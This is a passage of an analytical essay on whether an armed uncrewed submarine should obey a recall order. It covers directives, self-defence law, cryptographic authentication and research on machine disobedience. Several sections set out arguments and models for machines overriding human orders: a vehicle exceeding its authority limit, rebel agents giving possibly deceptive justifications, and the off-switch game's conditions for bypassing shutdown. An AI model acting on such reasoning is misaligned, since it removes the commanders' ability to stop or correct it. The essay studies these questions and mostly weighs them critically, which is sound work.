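Devitt reports extensive evidence from medicine that care directives fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly and few people can foresee the choices that will arise. She thinks directives may work better for machines, since a navy can restrict them to functions it can plan for, and they will not change their minds. This is a fair answer for a seabed survey but a weaker one for an armed patrol, where an enemy may look for situations that the directive failed to cover. Hospitals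 also have relatives and doctors who can interpret a badly worded directive using what they know about the patient, whereas the *Petrel* has only its software.

### A detour without permission

Hepworth and colleagues adopt Devitt's phrase but want to give the machine more freedom. In their version, the commander gives an intent and the machine works out how to achieve it. They illustrate this with a fictional ground vehicle that carries an unconscious soldier to a field hospital after enemy fire has ruled out a helicopter.

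The commander gives the mission aloud, and the vehicle offers three routes: a fast one over open ground, a slower one under trees, and a steep, well-hidden one that might exhaust its battery. The commander picks the route under trees and tells the vehicle to put concealment ahead of speed. It must report if its risk of detection rises above normal limits. If leaving the route adds more than 5% to the journey time, it must notify the commander and recommend what to do. The vehicle repeats the mission and its main constraints back, as a soldier would, and sets off.

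On the way, the vehicle starts to raise dust and slows down to stay hidden. This adds 2–3% to the journey, so it informs the commander and carries on. Then it comes to a fallen tree, and the only workable detour adds 7%. It sends a message about the detour and, when the message fails to get through, takes the detour anyway. The commander receives the news when the vehicle is partway round and approves, and the soldier reaches surgery.

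Strictly speaking, the commander asked only for a notification and a recommendation if a detour exceeded 5%, and did not forbid a longer one. But Hepworth and colleagues describe 5% as the limit of what the vehicle may decide alone, and they say the vehicle exceeded its risk threshold "in service of the greater mission intent". They regard this as mission command working properly. Most officers would probably agree, given that a wounded man was on board and a few minutes were at stake.

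The same reasoning is alarming on the *Petrel*. Suppose its commander's intent is to keep the shipping lane free of mines, and its permission to fire lapses on the thirtieth day. On the thirty-first day, the boat is out of contact and detects a ship laying mines. Software that relaxes a limit when it obstructs the purpose would fire, which the expiry date was supposed to prevent. Approval halfway through is no use once a torpedo has hit. A commander who wants to rely on advance authority therefore has to specify which limits the boat may stretch and which it may not. The fictional commander did not do this.

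The two versions also assign responsibility differently. Devitt wants a particular person to answer for each action, whereas Hepworth and colleagues hold the military unit as a whole accountable and try to shape how the machine decides rather than predict what it will do. Careful officers given Devitt's directive could probably predict whether the *Petrel* would stay. If they had only a broad statement of intent, they might well disagree, and the software would in practice make the decision. There is also a practical problem, because Hepworth and colleagues list "communication, communication, and communication" as a requirement of mission command, and their vehicle lost contact for only part of one journey.

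### Whether an empty boat can act in self-defence

Even people who want humans to make every decision to fire often allow an exception for immediate self-defence. Gary Roughead, a retired admiral who once led the US Navy, said in October 2026 that humans would keep those decisions except in that case. The exception sounds modest because it is familiar from crewed ships, whose captains don't need permission to shoot down a missile that is about to hit them.

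This view would also be fairly easy to defend for an uncrewed vessel that is protecting people nearby. Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* reports that an American carrier group, which has thousands of sailors, deployed that month with an uncrewed surface vessel. The navy has not disclosed what the vessel carries, though the acting navy secretary remarked, "Imagine having more guns out there". The *Petrel*, by contrast, is alone, so an attack on it would kill nobody on its side.

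Legal writing on unit self-defence mostly assumes that someone could be harmed. Trumbull, in *The Basis of Unit Self-Defense and Implications for the Use of Force*, starts from commanders' responsibility to protect their own troops. Cole, Drew and colleagues (2009), in *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement*, a guide by military lawyers from four countries, write that unit commanders may defend other units of their nation as well as their own. They add that forces may use deadly force against people who pose an imminent threat to life, but that national views on other circumstances vary widely. The case of a submarine with no one aboard falls among those disputed circumstances.

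Opinio Juris' *Unit Self-Defence* (2014) suggests that unit self-defence can be thought of partly as the ordinary criminal-law right to defend oneself and others, and partly as a small share of the state's right of self-defence, which the state delegates to its units. The criminal-law right does not help an uncrewed boat, but the state's right might, because an attack on a naval vessel can be an attack on the state even if nobody is aboard.

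The International Court of Justice and the United States disagree about how serious an attack must be to justify self-defence. The court reserves self-defence for the gravest uses of force, while the United States holds that any illegal use of force is enough. An article published by SPIL Mumbai, an Indian international law society, explains the American position and warns that the court's rule lets states harass others just below the threshold without fear of a military response. *The US is Trying to Unilaterally Shape the International Rules*, published by the Chinese think tank SCSPI, objects that Washington is lowering the threshold on its own when it should have negotiated the change. If a patrol craft rammed the *Petrel*, the American position would make it much easier to claim that firing a torpedo in response was self-defence. In 2021 the Naval Law Review published an article by Lucianna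 Stamper, a US Navy lawyer, on whether states may use force to defend unmanned systems.

Navies have practical reasons to want uncrewed submarines to have a right of self-defence. Without it, a coastal state can sink or seize one with little danger to its own sailors, and may recover codes and two working torpedoes.

But the Sanremo handbook permits force in self-defence only if peaceful alternatives are exhausted, unavailable or insufficient, and an uncrewed boat has alternatives that a crewed one lacks. It can erase its codes and flood itself, costing the navy only money. The handbook also tells forces to warn an attacker when circumstances permit, which a hidden boat can hardly do without revealing itself. Killing a patrol crew to save an uncrewed boat is therefore very hard to justify as self-defence in peacetime. In wartime the question matters less, because the boat's navy may attack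 enemy warships anyway.

A navy could instead authorise force to protect the boat as property. The Sanremo handbook lists property under separate rules, including rules for "mission essential" items, and notes that some national laws restrict deadly force for this purpose. Under the handbook's method, commanders must assume they lack any authority the rules do not mention, apart from individual and unit self-defence. The navy would therefore have to decide that the boat was worth killing for and put that decision in writing, which is more demanding than assuming the boat has the same right of self-defence as a crewed ship.

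Self-defence also does not cover the *Petrel*'s permission to fire on minelayers, since a ship dropping mines in a lane is not attacking the boat. According to the *Operational Law Handbook 2020* (2020), the American rules of engagement give separate guidance on self-defence and on force to accomplish a mission. Firing to save the tanker would count as defence of others, which in some countries does not cover foreign citizens.

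### When a genuine recall arrives

Advance authority works best when the *Petrel*'s recall never arrives. The boat follows its directive while out of contact, and the person who signed the directive answers for the result. Advance authority can also cover a recall that arrives damaged, provided the commander decided before departure what the boat should do with messages that fail the check. It does not justify software deciding by itself to stay after receiving a genuine recall, because no human authorised that, though it could look as if someone had if the commander's intent is vague enough.

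The remaining case is the order, given at departure, to keep tracking a minelayer even after a recall. People who hold this view must say either that advance authority applies only while the commander is silent, or that some orders given before departure outrank later ones.

The medical model supports the first answer. Doctors follow a care directive while the patient cannot decide, but if the patient wakes up lucid, they ask what the patient wants. Devitt's directives likewise govern machines "that fall outside of communication with humans", and a *Petrel* that has just received and authenticated a message is back in communication, at least for the moment. Mission command also supports this answer, because it lets subordinates choose the means while the commander sets the aim and may change it. A submarine that stays after the commander has changed the aim to leaving is no longer exercising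 initiative in that sense.

In medicine, an earlier instruction is sometimes meant to override a later one. Some people with recurring mental illness sign directives asking doctors to treat them in a future crisis even if they refuse at the time, because they expect to think less clearly then. A navy could similarly argue that it spent weeks preparing the departure orders with lawyers, while a frightened or exhausted officer may send the recall. That will sometimes be true, but the *Petrel*'s recall followed an agreement between two governments that nobody could have planned for nineteen days earlier. Calm planning does not make up for missing information, and a navy that worries about hasty recalls can require a second officer to confirm them.

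An earlier order might also prevail simply because of rank. If a fleet commander ordered the boat to keep tracking, a junior officer may have no power to recall it. But that rule governs who may recall the boat, and the fleet commander still can.

The version of this view in which authority ends when a valid recall arrives is much easier to defend, and it is closer to strict obedience than it first appears. Under both, the *Petrel* would come home on the nineteenth day if the message got through. They differ on whether the navy should have sent it out armed, knowing that a recall might not reach it.

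## The view that a machine should sometimes refuse an order

The third view allows an exception even to a genuine recall: if leaving would do great harm, the *Petrel* should stay.

Researchers, including some who worked for the US Navy, have written a good deal about machines that refuse orders. Most of this writing is about orders to attack, and a good argument for letting a machine refuse those may not support letting it refuse an order to withdraw.

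### Refusing to fire and refusing to stop

The roboticist Ronald Arkin is probably the best-known defender of the view that a machine should sometimes refuse an order. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (2009), Arkin, Wagner and Duncan ask whether a lethal autonomous machine has a right, or even a responsibility, to refuse an unethical order. They answer "an unequivocal yes", reasoning that soldiers have to obey only lawful orders.

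In Arkin's designs, though, refusing means not firing. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes a component that checks every lethal action the machine's planning software proposes. If the laws of war or the rules of engagement forbid the action, the governor replaces it with a "null response", and the weapon does not fire. The governor also warns the operator and notifies the planning software, which can look for another plan. Arkin's chapter in UNODA (2017), a collection from the UN's disarmament office, adds that an attack needs a positive obligation from a human commander. A recall would presumably cancel that obligation, so a *Petrel* with Arkin's governor would have no grounds to fire on the minelayer after the recall.

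Arkin and his co-authors also distrust the suggestion that machines might set aside their rules of engagement in certain emergencies, and they keep such exceptions out of the software. Following the philosopher Michael Walzer, they accept that someone might have to break the laws of war in the face of an "imminent catastrophe", but they hold that only a human commander or statesman may do so, and must then bear the guilt. A recall order is not a law of war, but a submarine that ignored one because of an imminent disaster would be making much the same kind of exception.

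The work closest to the submarine case comes from the US Naval Postgraduate School (NPS). Researchers there write ethical constraints into a maritime robot's mission plan. The plan is a fixed set of states with fixed rules for moving between them, so operators can test it exhaustively before departure. Arkin's chapter reports a test in which an undersea vehicle completed a search while avoiding areas its operators had put off limits. Here too the machine held back, in this case on instructions people gave it before it left.

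A machine that refuses to fire withholds force its commander ordered, whereas one that refuses to stop keeps acting after its commander has called it off. With a governor on board, the *Petrel* can launch a torpedo only if the commander and the software both allow it. If the boat may refuse a recall, the software alone can keep the torpedoes in the strait. A wrongful refusal to fire is also easier to correct. A governor that wrongly blocks an attack may let an enemy escape, and people may die as a result, but Arkin's design lets an operator lift the block after formally accepting responsibility. If the boat wrongly refuses to leave, its commander has already used the order meant to correct such mistakes.

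The lawyers Grimal and Pollard (2021), in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, go further than Arkin. They imagine future machines, much more capable than today's, that put every order through several checks. The machine first authenticates the order, then checks whether it distinguishes civilians from military targets, whether the expected civilian harm is proportionate, and whether the attacker has taken feasible precautions. It then compares the order with other treaties and with national doctrine. If an order fails, the machine may query it but accept a similar order afterwards, reject it but still consider similar orders, or reject it and block similar orders in future.

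A recall would pass most of these checks easily because it involves no attack. It could fail the later comparison with treaties and doctrine, so the test does allow a boat to refuse one. But the last of the three responses, blocking similar orders in future, is alarming if the order is a recall, because the navy could then never call the boat back.

Grimal and Pollard compare their proposal to an aircraft's anti-stall system, which corrects a pilot's error automatically and is a real example of a machine that rightly persists against a human's instructions. They acknowledge that anti-stall systems also have a bad record. Regulators grounded Boeing's 737 Max in 2019 after two crashes in which a malfunctioning anti-stall system pushed the nose down against the pilots' efforts.

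### Sailors in the water

If a machine should refuse unlawful orders, it matters whether an order to withdraw can be unlawful. The hardest case for strict obedience is one in which the tanker has already struck a mine and sunk by the time the recall arrives. The *Petrel* has detected twenty of the tanker's crew in the water, and the nearest ship is six hours away. The commander may not know about the sailors, or may know and put the agreement between the governments first. Either way, a boat that always obeys will leave them to drown.

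People at sea have a long-standing duty to rescue anyone in danger of drowning. Sparrow and Lucas describe it as a form of social insurance, because everyone who goes to sea may one day need help and is safer if others must give it. The duty covers people of any nationality, including enemy sailors, who are out of the fight once they are in the water. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea includes it, and the Second Geneva Convention of 1949 requires the parties to a war to search for the shipwrecked after each engagement.

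In 1942 the German submarine service received almost exactly the order in question. That September, the submarine U-156 sank the British liner *Laconia*, discovered Italian prisoners of war among the passengers, and began to pick up survivors. An American aircraft bombed it during the rescue. Admiral Karl Dönitz then ordered his submarines to stop rescuing the crews of ships they sank. Software built for strict obedience would carry out such an order every time.

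The duty has always applied only when a vessel can help without endangering itself and those on board. A crewed submarine that surfaces beside a life raft may lose its own crew, so its captain often has a good reason to leave. The *Petrel* has nobody aboard. Sparrow and Lucas therefore suggest that the duty may bind an uncrewed vessel more strictly than a crewed one, perhaps even while fighting continues nearby.

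They expect navies to reply that losing the boat could endanger friendly forces who depend on it, but they doubt that other countries would accept putting a machine's safety ahead of drowning people. The navies' reply is especially weak after a recall, because the commander has just ended the mission and probably no one still depends on the boat to complete it. A navy could still fear that an enemy would capture the boat and its torpedoes on the surface. That would be a real loss, but it hardly justifies twenty deaths.

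The limit on ability is a bigger problem. Nobody blames a cruise missile for failing to rescue the crew of the ship it hit, and the *Petrel* cannot lift survivors out of the sea or carry them. Sparrow and Lucas suggest that large armed boats could carry inflatable rafts or emergency beacons, and that sending them out with no means of helping might be unethical in itself. If the *Petrel* has a raft and a beacon, it can release both within minutes and then leave. If it has neither and cannot transmit, staying may save nobody. Obeying the recall would therefore lead to deaths only if staying would help, for example because the boat can follow a drifting raft and report its position until a ship arrives.

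That still leaves some cases in which the boat ought to stay. But the navy can cover them in the departure orders, and arguably must. The Law of the Sea convention calls for states to place the duty to help people in danger at sea on a ship's master, and the *Petrel* has none. The orders could require the boat to lock its torpedoes, surface, transmit the survivors' position and stay for up to twelve hours, even after a recall. A boat that followed those orders would not strictly be overriding the recall.

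Defenders of strict obedience would have to give up their claim that a recall cancels every conflicting earlier order, but they would lose fairly little. The coastal state has less reason to suspect a trick from a boat on the surface broadcasting a distress call than from one hiding in the lane. An enemy could float a raft full of dummies to hold the boat in place, but only for twelve hours and with no risk that the boat would fire. The duty of rescue does not support staying submerged and torpedoing the minelayer before anyone is in the water.

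### Objecting and then leaving

A recall can also be lawful but mistaken, and the broadest defence of machine refusal covers this case. *The AI Rebellion* (Aha and Coman, 2017) was written at the US Naval Research Laboratory, but it is a research proposal, not navy policy. It defines a rebel agent as an AI that can object to or reject the goals or courses of action that others assign to it, or challenge how others behave. Staying in the strait after a recall would be what the paper calls non-compliance, in which a machine rejects a request to change its own behaviour.

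Their examples support a milder claim. They describe seven episodes in the life of a woman called Cara, who says no to her parents as a small child and later, as an engineer, refuses to continue a project until her supervisor delays the release to fix a dangerous flaw. They then ask why the same behaviour should seem sinister if Cara is an AI. But the engineer's refusal halts something dangerous, and Cara does not carry on with anything in the seven episodes after a person in authority has told her to stop.

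Aha and Coman's most useful point for the *Petrel* is that rebellion usually begins when the two sides have different information. The natural remedy is for the boat to transmit its sonar record, ask the commander to confirm the recall, and leave if the commander does. Aha and Coman use "rebellion" for anything from reluctance to outright refusal, so this would already count as rebellion, though even a strict navy would have little reason to object.

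Once the boat cannot transmit, it cannot explain whether it is leaving or staying. If it stays, the navy may learn the reason only from the boat's records. In *AI Rebel Agents*, Coman and Aha (2018) discuss what they call counternarrative intelligence, the ability to produce accounts that justify a rebellion, "either sincerely or deceptively". Software that could write a false justification for staying would be worse for an inquiry than software that kept only a plain log.

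### Why a disobedient robot can do better

There is also a mathematical argument for refusing orders, including a recall. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a human who knows what she wants but sometimes gives the wrong order. The robot tries to serve her but has to work out her preferences from her orders. On each turn she orders an action, and the robot either obeys or does what it estimates she would prefer.

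They prove that a robot which makes the best use of this evidence never does worse on average than one that always obeys, and does better unless the human is perfectly rational. In their simulations, which gave the robot ten possible actions on each turn, its advantage over a blindly obedient robot grew as it learned, while its obedience fell until it followed only the orders that were right. One of their examples is a self-driving car, which should let its owner take over if she thinks it is going too fast in the snow but should not let a child switch on manual driving by accident.

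The proof assumes that the robot's model of the human includes everything she cares about. When Milli and colleagues left some of those things out, the robot disobeyed more than it should have and could do worse than if it had obeyed blindly, a loss they call "rebellion regret". Adding irrelevant considerations was much less harmful, because the robot became more obedient and still learned to do better than one that always obeyed.

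The *Petrel*'s commander has recalled it because two governments reached an agreement, but its software might weigh only ships, mines, casualties and the boat's own safety. If so, there may be no weighting of those considerations that makes leaving look best while a tanker is approaching a minefield. Milli and colleagues show that their learning robot never follows an order that no possible set of preferences, as it models them, would justify. If the *Petrel* worked the same way and had no such weighting, it would ignore the recall however good the commander's reasons were.

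As a safeguard, Milli and colleagues suggest that the robot obey its first few orders whatever it calculates, and check whether its model can explain them. If the model often cannot, it is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. Their simulation used ten orders for this check. A submarine recalled once a year would take a decade to receive ten recalls, and routine instructions about course and depth would be a poor substitute. Milli and colleagues want robots to decide eventually when to obey, but for now to "err on the side of obedience".

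### The off-switch game

Three of the same four researchers had already studied the order to stop by itself. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, imagine a robot considering an action that may be good or bad for a human. The robot has three options:

- act at once and bypass the off switch
- switch itself off, which is worth zero
- announce the action and wait, so that the human can either allow it or switch the robot off

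The robot aims to do whatever is good for the human, but it is unsure what that is. If she always chooses correctly, waiting for her decision is never worse than the alternatives, because she will allow a good action and stop a bad one. This is true even if the robot is highly confident that the action is good. Her decision gives the robot information about what is good for her, which it would lose by disabling the off switch.

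The result changes if the human makes mistakes. If the robot is certain that an action is good, waiting can only give her the chance to stop it wrongly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the example of a car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not show the child a big red off switch. For a robot whose beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve, they derive a formula for what it gains by waiting, compared with its next best option:

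gain from waiting = σ² × s − |μ| × c

Here μ is the robot's best estimate of the action's value, and σ² is the variance of its beliefs, which measures its uncertainty. The term s measures how much more likely the human becomes to allow the action as its true value rises, so it is large if she judges well. The term c is the probability that she will overrule the robot's best guess. Waiting for her decision helps the robot a lot if it is uncertain and she judges well, but may leave it worse off if it is confident and she is erratic.

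Designers cannot solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), which reworks the model, notes that a robot that is too uncertain defers too often to be of much use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues want the robot's uncertainty to be accurate, and warn that an overconfident agent "will be difficult to correct".

### The recall in numbers

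The *Petrel*'s situation differs from the original game in one respect, which is that the commander has already given the order and the software has to decide how much weight to give it. Suppose that staying is worth +10 if it is right and −20 if it is wrong, and that withdrawing is worth 0. Before the recall arrives, the software estimates a 90% probability that staying is right. The commander recalls a boat that should stay with probability *e*, and fails to recall one that should leave with the same probability.

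A recall can come about in two ways. Either staying is right and the commander has made a mistake, which has a probability of 0.9*e*, or staying is wrong and the commander has decided correctly, which has a probability of 0.1(1 − *e*). Once the boat has received the order, staying pays only if

0.9*e* × 10 > 0.1(1 − *e*) × 20

This simplifies to *e* > 2/11, or about 18%. By this calculation, the boat should obey a commander who is wrong one time in ten and ignore one who is wrong three times in ten. In the second case, the recall lowers the probability that staying is right from 90% to 79%. Staying is the better choice whenever that probability is above two thirds, so the software keeps the boat in the strait.

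Now suppose that the software is overconfident, and that in situations like this one staying is right only 60% of the time. The condition becomes

0.6*e* × 10 > 0.4(1 − *e*) × 20

so *e* must be above 8/14, or about 57%. On the true odds, staying pays only if the commander is wrong more often than right, and a navy with a commander like that should replace the commander.

However, the software still uses 90%. If the commander errs 30% of the time, the software stays because 30% is above its threshold of 18%. Staying is right in 18% of all missions, for a gain of 10 each, and wrong in 28%, for a loss of 20 each. The average loss is 3.8 per mission, counting missions with no recall as zero.

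| With a commander who errs 30% of the time | If the software's 90% is accurate | If the true figure is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Commander's error rate above which staying pays | 18% | 57% |
| Probability that staying is right after a recall | 79% | 39% |
| Average result per mission of ignoring the recall | +1.3 | −3.8 |

The software makes the same calculation and decision in both columns, so nothing on board shows which column the boat is in. The important property is calibration, meaning that events the software rates as 90% likely happen about 90% of the time. If these were the only two possibilities, the navy would benefit on average from letting the boat ignore recalls only if it was more than about 75% sure that the software was well calibrated.

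The software can also misjudge how often the commander errs. Suppose its 90% estimate is accurate and the commander errs only 10% of the time, but the software assumes 30%. It then stays when it should leave and loses an average of 0.9 per mission. This example does not address whether tests could establish that a boat's software is well calibrated, or whether the software could ever match the judgement of Nelson, who ignored a signal to withdraw at Copenhagen.

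### What the numbers leave out

The payoffs are invented, and the answer depends heavily on them. If a boat that wrongly stays might sink the wrong ship in peacetime, −200 may be more realistic than −20. At −200, even a well-calibrated boat that was 90% sure would have to leave unless the commander was wrong more than 69% of the time.

The calculation also treats each recall as an isolated event, so it leaves out the damage that any refusal does to a government's credibility when it promises to withdraw. Deducting 5 points from every refusal for this damage raises the threshold from 18% to 36%.

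Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out a different limitation. In their game, the robot can learn about the value of the action only from the human's decision. If it had other sources of information, it might do best to disable the switch, learn more and then decide. Similarly, the *Petrel* could keep staying a few more hours to listen without ever formally refusing to leave.

The model's biggest omission is authority. It represents an order as evidence about what would be best, which the software may outweigh with other evidence, but an order in a navy also settles who decides. A lieutenant who thinks there is a 79% chance that the admiral is wrong does not gain the right to stay, and officers can plan around one another because they know this. Someone can therefore accept every number in the table and still think the boat should leave.

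Finally, in the model, the commander speaks only once. Suppose instead that a second officer, who also errs 30% of the time but independently of the first, reviews the case and confirms the recall. Staying now has an expected gain of 0.81 and an expected loss of 0.98, so even the software that is 90% sure would leave. This result requires the officers' errors to be independent, which they are not if both officers rely on the same report and neither has heard about the minelayer.

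## Whether the order would arrive and be recognised as genuine

Before the *Petrel* can obey or refuse a recall, the message has to travel from headquarters to the strait and get through seawater, and the boat's software has to verify that it came from the right people. The commander sees almost none of this and may wait a day or more to learn whether the boat received the message.

### Four ways to reach a submerged boat

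Seawater conducts electricity, and conductors absorb radio waves. The higher the frequency, the faster the signal fades. In ordinary seawater it falls to about 37% of its strength over a distance of roughly

distance in metres = 250 / √(frequency in hertz)

and falls by the same proportion again over each further stretch of that length. For a short-wave signal at 10 megahertz the distance is 8 centimetres, so even a shallow boat hears nothing. At 20 kilohertz, in the very low frequency (VLF) band that navies use to reach submarines, it is about 1.8 metres, and a powerful transmitter can reach a boat 10 or 20 metres down.

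VLF is one of four main channels. The figures below are typical ones, since navies do not publish the performance of their own systems.

| Channel | Depth of the boat | Range | Data rate (bits per second) | Direction | Cost in stealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLF radio | 10–20 m, or deeper with a floating wire antenna | Thousands of kilometres | 50–300 | To the boat only | The boat emits nothing, but must stay shallow or trail a wire |
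| Acoustic signalling | Any | A few kilometres at high data rates, tens of kilometres at low ones | Thousands close up, tens far away | Both ways | Anyone in range can hear the sender |
| Satellite | Mast or buoy at the surface | Worldwide | 2,400 to several million | Both ways | Radar may spot the mast or buoy, and a transmission can reveal the boat's position |
| Relay through another vessel | Any, within acoustic range of the relay | Worldwide, through the relay | That of the acoustic link | Both ways | The relay shows roughly where the boat is |

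A VLF transmitter on land needs antennas hundreds of metres tall, which the boat cannot carry, so it cannot acknowledge a recall by VLF. Sound works in both directions but travels at only about 1,500 metres per second, so a message takes 20 seconds to cover 30 kilometres, and echoes from the surface and the seabed garble it. Albrecht, Braun and colleagues, in *The Limits of Meaningful Human Control of AI in the Maritime Domain*, count this delay among the reasons nobody can supervise each decision of an underwater vehicle. A cable would be faster, but its length limits the boat's range.

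A satellite link is the most useful channel for a boat in hiding, and the most dangerous. A buoy on a tether lets the boat stay deeper, but the buoy is visible. A relay exposes another vessel instead, such as a small surface drone with a satellite antenna above the water and an acoustic modem below. But in the *Petrel*'s strait, that drone would have to loiter within a few miles of the patrol craft the *Petrel* is avoiding, and the coastal state could jam it or tow it away.

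An order to withdraw, with a serial number and a security code, might take only 200 bits, which a slow VLF broadcast can send in four seconds. Sending the boat's evidence for staying would take far longer. One megabyte of sonar recording would occupy a basic satellite link for almost an hour, with the mast up throughout, so a *Petrel* questioning its recall would have to send a brief summary instead.

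Little is public about which of these channels the new boats use. Army Recognition's *UK Excalibur Unmanned Submarine first sea trial strengthens AUKUS Maritime projection* (2025) reports, without giving a source, that Excalibur receives mission updates acoustically when submerged and by satellite when surfaced. If that list is complete, Excalibur lacks the one long-range channel it could use without breaking the surface.

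Even a navy with perfect equipment might choose to communicate rarely with an uncrewed submarine. This helps keep the boat hidden, and *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies in the Maritime Environment* (2015), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), points out that it also makes the boat harder to jam or take over. But the owner then cannot check that the boat is working properly. UNIDIR concludes that the quality that makes these machines most useful is also the most worrying.

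### Controlling Excalibur from Australia

In July 2025, during the exercise Talisman Sabre, operators in Australia controlled Excalibur in British waters. The Royal Navy (2025) describes the trial as a successful test of communicating with the boat while it was submerged.

The Excalibur trial is weaker evidence than the distance suggests. Satellites and seabed cables routinely carry messages between Australia and Britain, and the difficult part of the route is the last stretch, through the water. The Royal Navy does not disclose the boat's depth, the channel, the data rate or the delay. Excalibur might have been towing a buoy, or a support vessel might have been relaying messages from a few hundred metres away. The Maritime Executive's *AUKUS Partners Test-Fire Torpedo From Drone Submarine off Scotland* (2026) notes that it is unclear what technology the navies used, or how a deployed boat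 and its control centre share a picture of the boat's surroundings.

The two governments also describe the event differently. According to the Australian Department of Defence (2025), Australia showed it could transfer "mission control" of the British boat from Jervis Bay back to Britain. The accounts are compatible if the Australians held control temporarily. However, a handover might need only a few short messages, while steering a submerged boat around a trawler would need a steady exchange.

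The same exercise included a test closer to the *Petrel*'s problem, in which the three AUKUS countries and Japan used underwater sound to give tasks to an uncrewed vehicle. The Australian Department of Defence elsewhere calls the vehicle large. The test shows that an order can reach a vehicle through the water, but the published accounts do not give the range.

Neither test, as described, involved an enemy trying to jam the signal or find the boat. Surface drones are also a poor guide to whether an order would reach a submarine, because a surface drone can keep its antenna in the air for the whole voyage. NIWC Atlantic, a US Navy engineering centre, set out in 2025 to show that it could command a small surface drone across the Atlantic.

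A recent improvement in navigation could make contact rarer. Submarines cannot rely entirely on satellite navigation, and they have to come up to use it. Excalibur has carried an experimental quantum clock that keeps its navigation accurate for longer. *Atlantic Bastion plans advancing*, a British government announcement of December 2025, says this lets a submarine stay submerged and covert for longer. A submarine that no longer needs to come up to find its position will come up for orders only if its navy schedules that separately.

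### Twelve hours between messages

The *Petrel* raises its antenna every twelve hours. If headquarters sends a recall at a random moment, the boat cannot receive it for six hours on average, or for twelve if it has just lowered the antenna. At 3 knots the boat travels 18 nautical miles in six hours and 36 in twelve. Both distances exceed the 12-mile width of a territorial sea, and a boat in the middle of the *Petrel*'s corridor is only 3 miles from the line on either side.

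After twelve hours of silence in open water, the boat could be anywhere in a circle of about 4,000 square nautical miles. It may have gone back and forth and ended up where it started, but headquarters cannot know that.

Missed antenna times make this much worse. If each attempt fails with probability *q*, independently of the others, the average delay in hours is

6 + 12 × *q* / (1 − *q*)

When half the attempts fail, the average delay is 18 hours, during which the boat could travel 54 miles. This average assumes that the failures are independent, which is optimistic because a patrol craft overhead at noon may well still be there at midnight.

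A government negotiating a withdrawal needs these figures before it agrees to a deadline. Suppose the two sides promise to clear the strait within 24 hours. If the *Petrel* receives the order at the last moment of a normal cycle, it has twelve hours left and can travel 36 miles, which may not be enough to leave the strait. If it misses one antenna time, it receives the order just as the deadline expires, and the navy breaks the agreement even though the boat obeys promptly.

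Listening more often would shorten the delay but increase the risk of detection. If the boat raised its antenna every two hours, the average delay would fall to one hour and the distance to 3 miles. Over a forty-day mission, it would raise the antenna 480 times instead of 80. If the chance of detection each time is one in a thousand, the chance of being detected at least once rises from about 8% to 38%. A navy might accept that risk in a calm month but not in a crisis, when quick recall matters most.

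Continuous VLF listening is a better compromise, at least for recalls. The boat trails a wire near the surface and receives an order within seconds without emitting anything, though this means the commander still gets no reply. The wire can snag, and it limits the boat's speed and depth, but the speed limit matters little on a patrol at 3 knots.

### Proving that a recall is genuine

An enemy who can forge a recall order can make uncrewed submarines withdraw without attacking them. A submarine that rejects every doubtful message is protected against forged orders, but it may also reject a genuine order from its commander.

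Modern cryptography solves most of this. Headquarters and the boat share a secret key, a long random number. Headquarters calculates a code from the key and the text of the order, and sends the code with the order. The boat does the same calculation and checks that the two codes match. An enemy without the key has to guess the code, and a 128-bit code has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values. The order also needs a date or serial number, included in the calculation, or an enemy could record a genuine recall and broadcast it again a year later.

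The weak point is the key, because an enemy might capture the boat that carries it. Each boat should therefore have its own key, so that capturing one boat does not endanger the others. Alternatively, headquarters can sign its orders with a key that never leaves the shore, while the boat carries a different key that can check signatures but cannot create them. An enemy who took the boat apart still could not forge a recall. These signatures are longer, often 512 bits or more, but even a slow VLF broadcast can send 512 bits in about ten seconds.

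Doubt remains when static has destroyed much of the message, or when the navy suspects that someone has stolen a key. The boat then has to act on a probability. Let *p* be the chance that the order is genuine. The boat should obey if

*p* × (cost of ignoring a real recall) > (1 − *p*) × (cost of obeying a false one)

Suppose *p* is only 0.2. Ignoring a real recall does 50 units of harm, because it could wreck the agreement between the two governments, and obeying a false one does 5, because a few days of surveillance are lost. Ignoring the message then has an expected harm of 0.2 × 50 = 10, and obeying it has an expected harm of 0.8 × 5 = 4. The *Petrel* should leave, even though the message is probably fake. With these figures, it should obey whenever *p* is above 1/11, or about 9%.

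The threshold is higher for an order to fire. If ignoring a real order to fire does 20 units of harm and obeying a false one does 500, because the boat sinks a ship in peacetime, the boat should fire only if *p* is above 96%. This is the argument for accepting weaker proof for a withdrawal than for an attack.

The objection is that enemies would notice this rule and exploit it. If boats leave on a 20% chance that the order is real, broadcasting fake recalls becomes worthwhile, and the fakes then lower *p*. Once fakes outnumber real recalls by more than ten to one, a boat following the rule ignores both, and the navy can no longer recall it. The value of 5 assigned to obeying a false recall would also be too low, because an enemy would send a fake when it wanted the strait empty, perhaps the night before laying mines, and one broadcast might remove every boat in the area. If the value is 250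 instead, the boat should leave only when *p* is above 83%.

This is a strong objection to obeying anything that looks vaguely like a recall, but the boat can accept weaker proof while helping an enemy very little. A recall is a standard message, so the boat can work out the day's 128-bit code beforehand. If static flips some bits, the boat can count how many still match. Random guessing gets about 64 right, and the chance of getting 100 or more is below one in ten billion, so a message with 100 matching bits is almost certainly a damaged original. The navy could accept 100 for a withdrawal and require all 128, plus a second message, before an attack.

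The length of the authentication code gives no protection if an enemy has stolen the key. A partial response may be best in this case, with the boat locking its torpedoes, staying quiet and listening for a second order under a reserve key. It should not surface to ask for confirmation, because an enemy could then use forged recalls to make hidden boats reveal themselves. Locking the torpedoes carries little risk in peacetime, but in wartime an enemy with the stolen key could disarm the boat just before an attack.

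### Orders that arrived and still went wrong

A submarine can also receive a recall that passes every check and still fail to carry it out. The best public evidence comes from press accounts of US Navy tests off California in 2025. The craft were small surface boats, so seawater was not blocking their radios.

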